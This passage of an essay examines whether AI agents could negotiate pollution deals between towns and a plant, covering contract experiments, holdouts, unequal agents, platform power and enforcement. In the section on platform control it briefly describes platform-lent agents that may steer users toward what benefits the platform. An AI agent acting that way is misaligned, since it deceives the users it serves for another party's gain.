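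When a program enforced the contracts, the pairs' combined scores rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Contracts in ordinary language, which another AI model interpreted at every turn, were less useful. On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal in 79% of games with program-enforced contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with ordinary-language contracts. The models dated from 2025, and current ones may do much better. Even so, towns would be wise to write terms that a program can check, such as a number of tons.

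Imas and Krishnan also tested larger groups. Each agent started with one good, wanted a different one, and had to barter for it. Trading worked well between two agents, but the success rate fell below 50% with 8 to 12 agents. The number of possible pairs grows from one with two agents to 66 with 12, and an agent may need several trades to get what it wants. A central planner helped slightly, and letting agents issue IOUs did not help much. An exchange with money raised the success rate to 100%. Imas and Krishnan concluded that agents need institutions designed for them.

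The failure of barter is less worrying for towns because they already use money. Adding participants may not be a problem for an exchange either. In *LLM-X* (2026), groups of 5, 9 and 12 agents negotiated through a shared system, and the average delay rose only from 1–3 milliseconds to 5–7. But an exchange is designed for trades between a buyer and a seller, while cleaning up a river may require hundreds of parties to accept the same agreement, which none of these experiments tested.

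ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a British research program with almost £50 million in funding, is building a site for harder tests, where AI agents will run small organizations that trade, make payments and operate machines. ARIA expects the site to open in early 2027. In the program's founding document, Obadia (2026) already states that AI is "collapsing" the costs of coordination.

### Who sets the initial rights

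Bargaining cannot decide who holds which rights at the start, and a lot of money depends on that. If the plant has the right to pollute, the towns pay it $400,000 a year to cut two tons and still suffer $500,000 of damage from the remaining two. If the towns have a right to clean air, the plant must pay them to accept those remaining two tons. Emitting those tons saves the plant $1.2 million, so the two sides might agree on $850,000. The plant cuts two tons in either case, but the towns are $1.25 million a year better off if they have the right to clean air.

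Krier calls the initial allocation of rights a "constitutional choice". He would start with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics. This works well for noise within a town, where one council answers to everybody involved, but less well between towns, because neither council can decide the other's rights. A state can decide for its towns, but the national government usually decides disputes between states.

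The choice can also change how much pollution there is. Krier notes that a poor farmer may sell the right to clean air cheaply because he needs the cash, and that people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

The national government could set these rights without dictating the outcome. Suppose the national three-ton rule remained in force but the two towns could jointly waive part of it. The plant would save $400,000 by not cutting the third ton, and the towns would suffer $250,000 of damage, so any payment to the towns between those amounts could benefit all three. Towns that could not reach a deal would still have the protection of the national rule.

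### Holdouts and false claims

If a deal needs everyone's consent, a single refusal can block it. If each of 5,000 households has a 99.9% chance of accepting a fair offer, the chance that all of them accept is less than 1%. Some of those who refuse may only be holding out for more money.

Krier proposes that residents form a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and the software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Because everyone receives the same price, Krier expects members to gain nothing by exaggerating. Anyone who names an absurd price anyway would pay a yearly fee based on it. At a rate of 1%, a homeowner who demanded $10 million would owe $100,000 a year.

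The club only partly solves the problem. If every member must agree and all receive the same price, that price has to satisfy the most demanding member, who can push it up by exaggerating. The plant can also lie about its costs or threaten to pollute more than it intends to. *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) points out that the theorem assumes the parties know how much an agreement is worth to one another. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, even with one buyer and one seller, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without outside money if each side knows only its own valuation and a deal may or may not be worthwhile. Faster bargaining does not remove this limit, though AI could reduce the uncertainty by estimating the plant's costs from public data.

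When the towns have to pay, each would also prefer that the other did. Lakeside would pay for the first ton by itself, but the second costs $200,000 and saves Lakeside only $150,000. Two towns can solve this if each agrees to pay on the condition that the other does. In a large group, members may still do better by staying out of the agreement. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds this problem among companies that replace workers with AI, which reduces demand for one another's products. An agreement to limit automation would fail even if negotiating it cost nothing, because each company would still gain by automating.

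Voting keeps holdouts from blocking an agreement. In the negotiation games of *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a proposal becomes the agreement as soon as it gets the required number of votes. But a group that can bind a minority and charge its members fees is a kind of government. A single town already has one, and towns along a river could create a joint one by agreeing in advance to accept majority votes. An upstream town that benefits from polluting has little reason to join, though, so a state or national government may have to make membership compulsory.

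False identities are easier to deal with locally. Shahidi and colleagues warn that one person could use agents to pose as many people, for example to claim damages several times. A town can check many such claims against its property and voter records.

### Richer parties with better agents

In two of its four parallel markets, Anthropic randomly gave some participants a weaker model. Across all the markets, sellers with the stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item and buyers with it paid $2.45 less, on an average price of about $20. People with the weaker model considered their deals just as fair. A poor town with a weaker model could likewise get worse terms in every negotiation without ever finding out.

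Small losses in individual negotiations could add up. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that agents may negotiate far more often than people can, which would give those with the best agents a larger advantage. People also differ in how well they instruct an agent, according to research by Imas, Lee and Misra described in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025).

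One reply is that a better agent mainly affects how the parties divide the gains. If the plant's agent gets $480,000 from the towns instead of $400,000, the plant still cuts two tons and the towns are still better off than with no deal. Shahidi and colleagues add that anyone can copy software at almost no cost, so good agents need not be as scarce as good lawyers. But if an agent's performance depends on how much computing power it uses, the best agents could remain expensive.

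The form of the contract also matters. In the board game, automatic contracts to pay for each other's moves raised the weaker player's score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. When Wyse and colleagues had the players bargain over points instead, the results were often one-sided. In 39% of the games with a stronger and a weaker player, only one player promised the other any points.

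Krier proposes that governments or charities pay for basic agents, much as governments pay for public defenders. Poor towns have the least money for agents, so a state or national government would probably have to pay for theirs. The towns could remain independent if they chose their own agents and the money came without conditions, but the government funding them could add conditions later, as it can with any grant.

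### Control of the platform where agents meet

Whoever runs the exchange could become a new center of power. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between agents that users bring with them and "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A platform's agent is convenient and may have better data, but it may steer users toward whatever benefits the platform. The platform could also shut out other agents. If one company handled all the pollution deals in a region, it could learn the most each town would pay.

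Krier relies on competition to keep agents loyal, because users can easily abandon a disloyal one. This argument is more convincing for agents than for exchanges, since Lakeside gains nothing by moving to an exchange that the plant does not use. In the Justified Posteriors interview *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, Krier said that local knowledge gives people a reason to adapt AI systems close to where they use them. But he did not expect complete decentralization, because large organizations such as Walmart still benefit from their scale.

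Towns could own an exchange together, as several German states own Dataport, or build one from the open-source tools that ARIA is funding. If a private company runs the exchange, Shahidi and colleagues favor rules that require platforms to work with outside agents. A single town could hardly enforce such rules against a national company, so a state or national government would have to do it.

### Enforcement, including against the center

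Escrow works well for routine payments. The towns could put about $33,000 into an account each month, and the plant would receive it once sensors confirmed the lower emissions. Neither side would then risk much more than a month's payment.

It works less well when one side has to invest first. Once the plant has installed a filter that lasts 20 years, the towns could refuse to pay the agreed price, knowing that the plant cannot return it. A court that can award damages makes the plant more willing to buy the filter. Krier calls enforcing contracts a "non-negotiable role for the state".

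The court does not have to be national. Two towns in the same state can use a state court, and Valencia's irrigators have run their own tribunal for centuries. For disputes between states or cantons, though, the neutral court is usually federal. U.S. states also need Congress's consent for agreements that would increase their power at the federal government's expense.

Agreements with the central government are the hardest to enforce. Krier acknowledges Acemoglu's point that people in power cannot credibly promise not to abuse it later, because nobody above them can hold them to the promise. For example, a canton might accept a nuclear waste site in return for 20 years of payments, and the national parliament might cancel them after five. Krier replies that public records of every deal would make this politically damaging, and that automated audits could expose abuses. Both would make a broken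 promise easier to see, but the canton would still need a court willing to rule against the national government, or voters elsewhere who cared. The canton would be safer asking for most of the money before the waste arrives.
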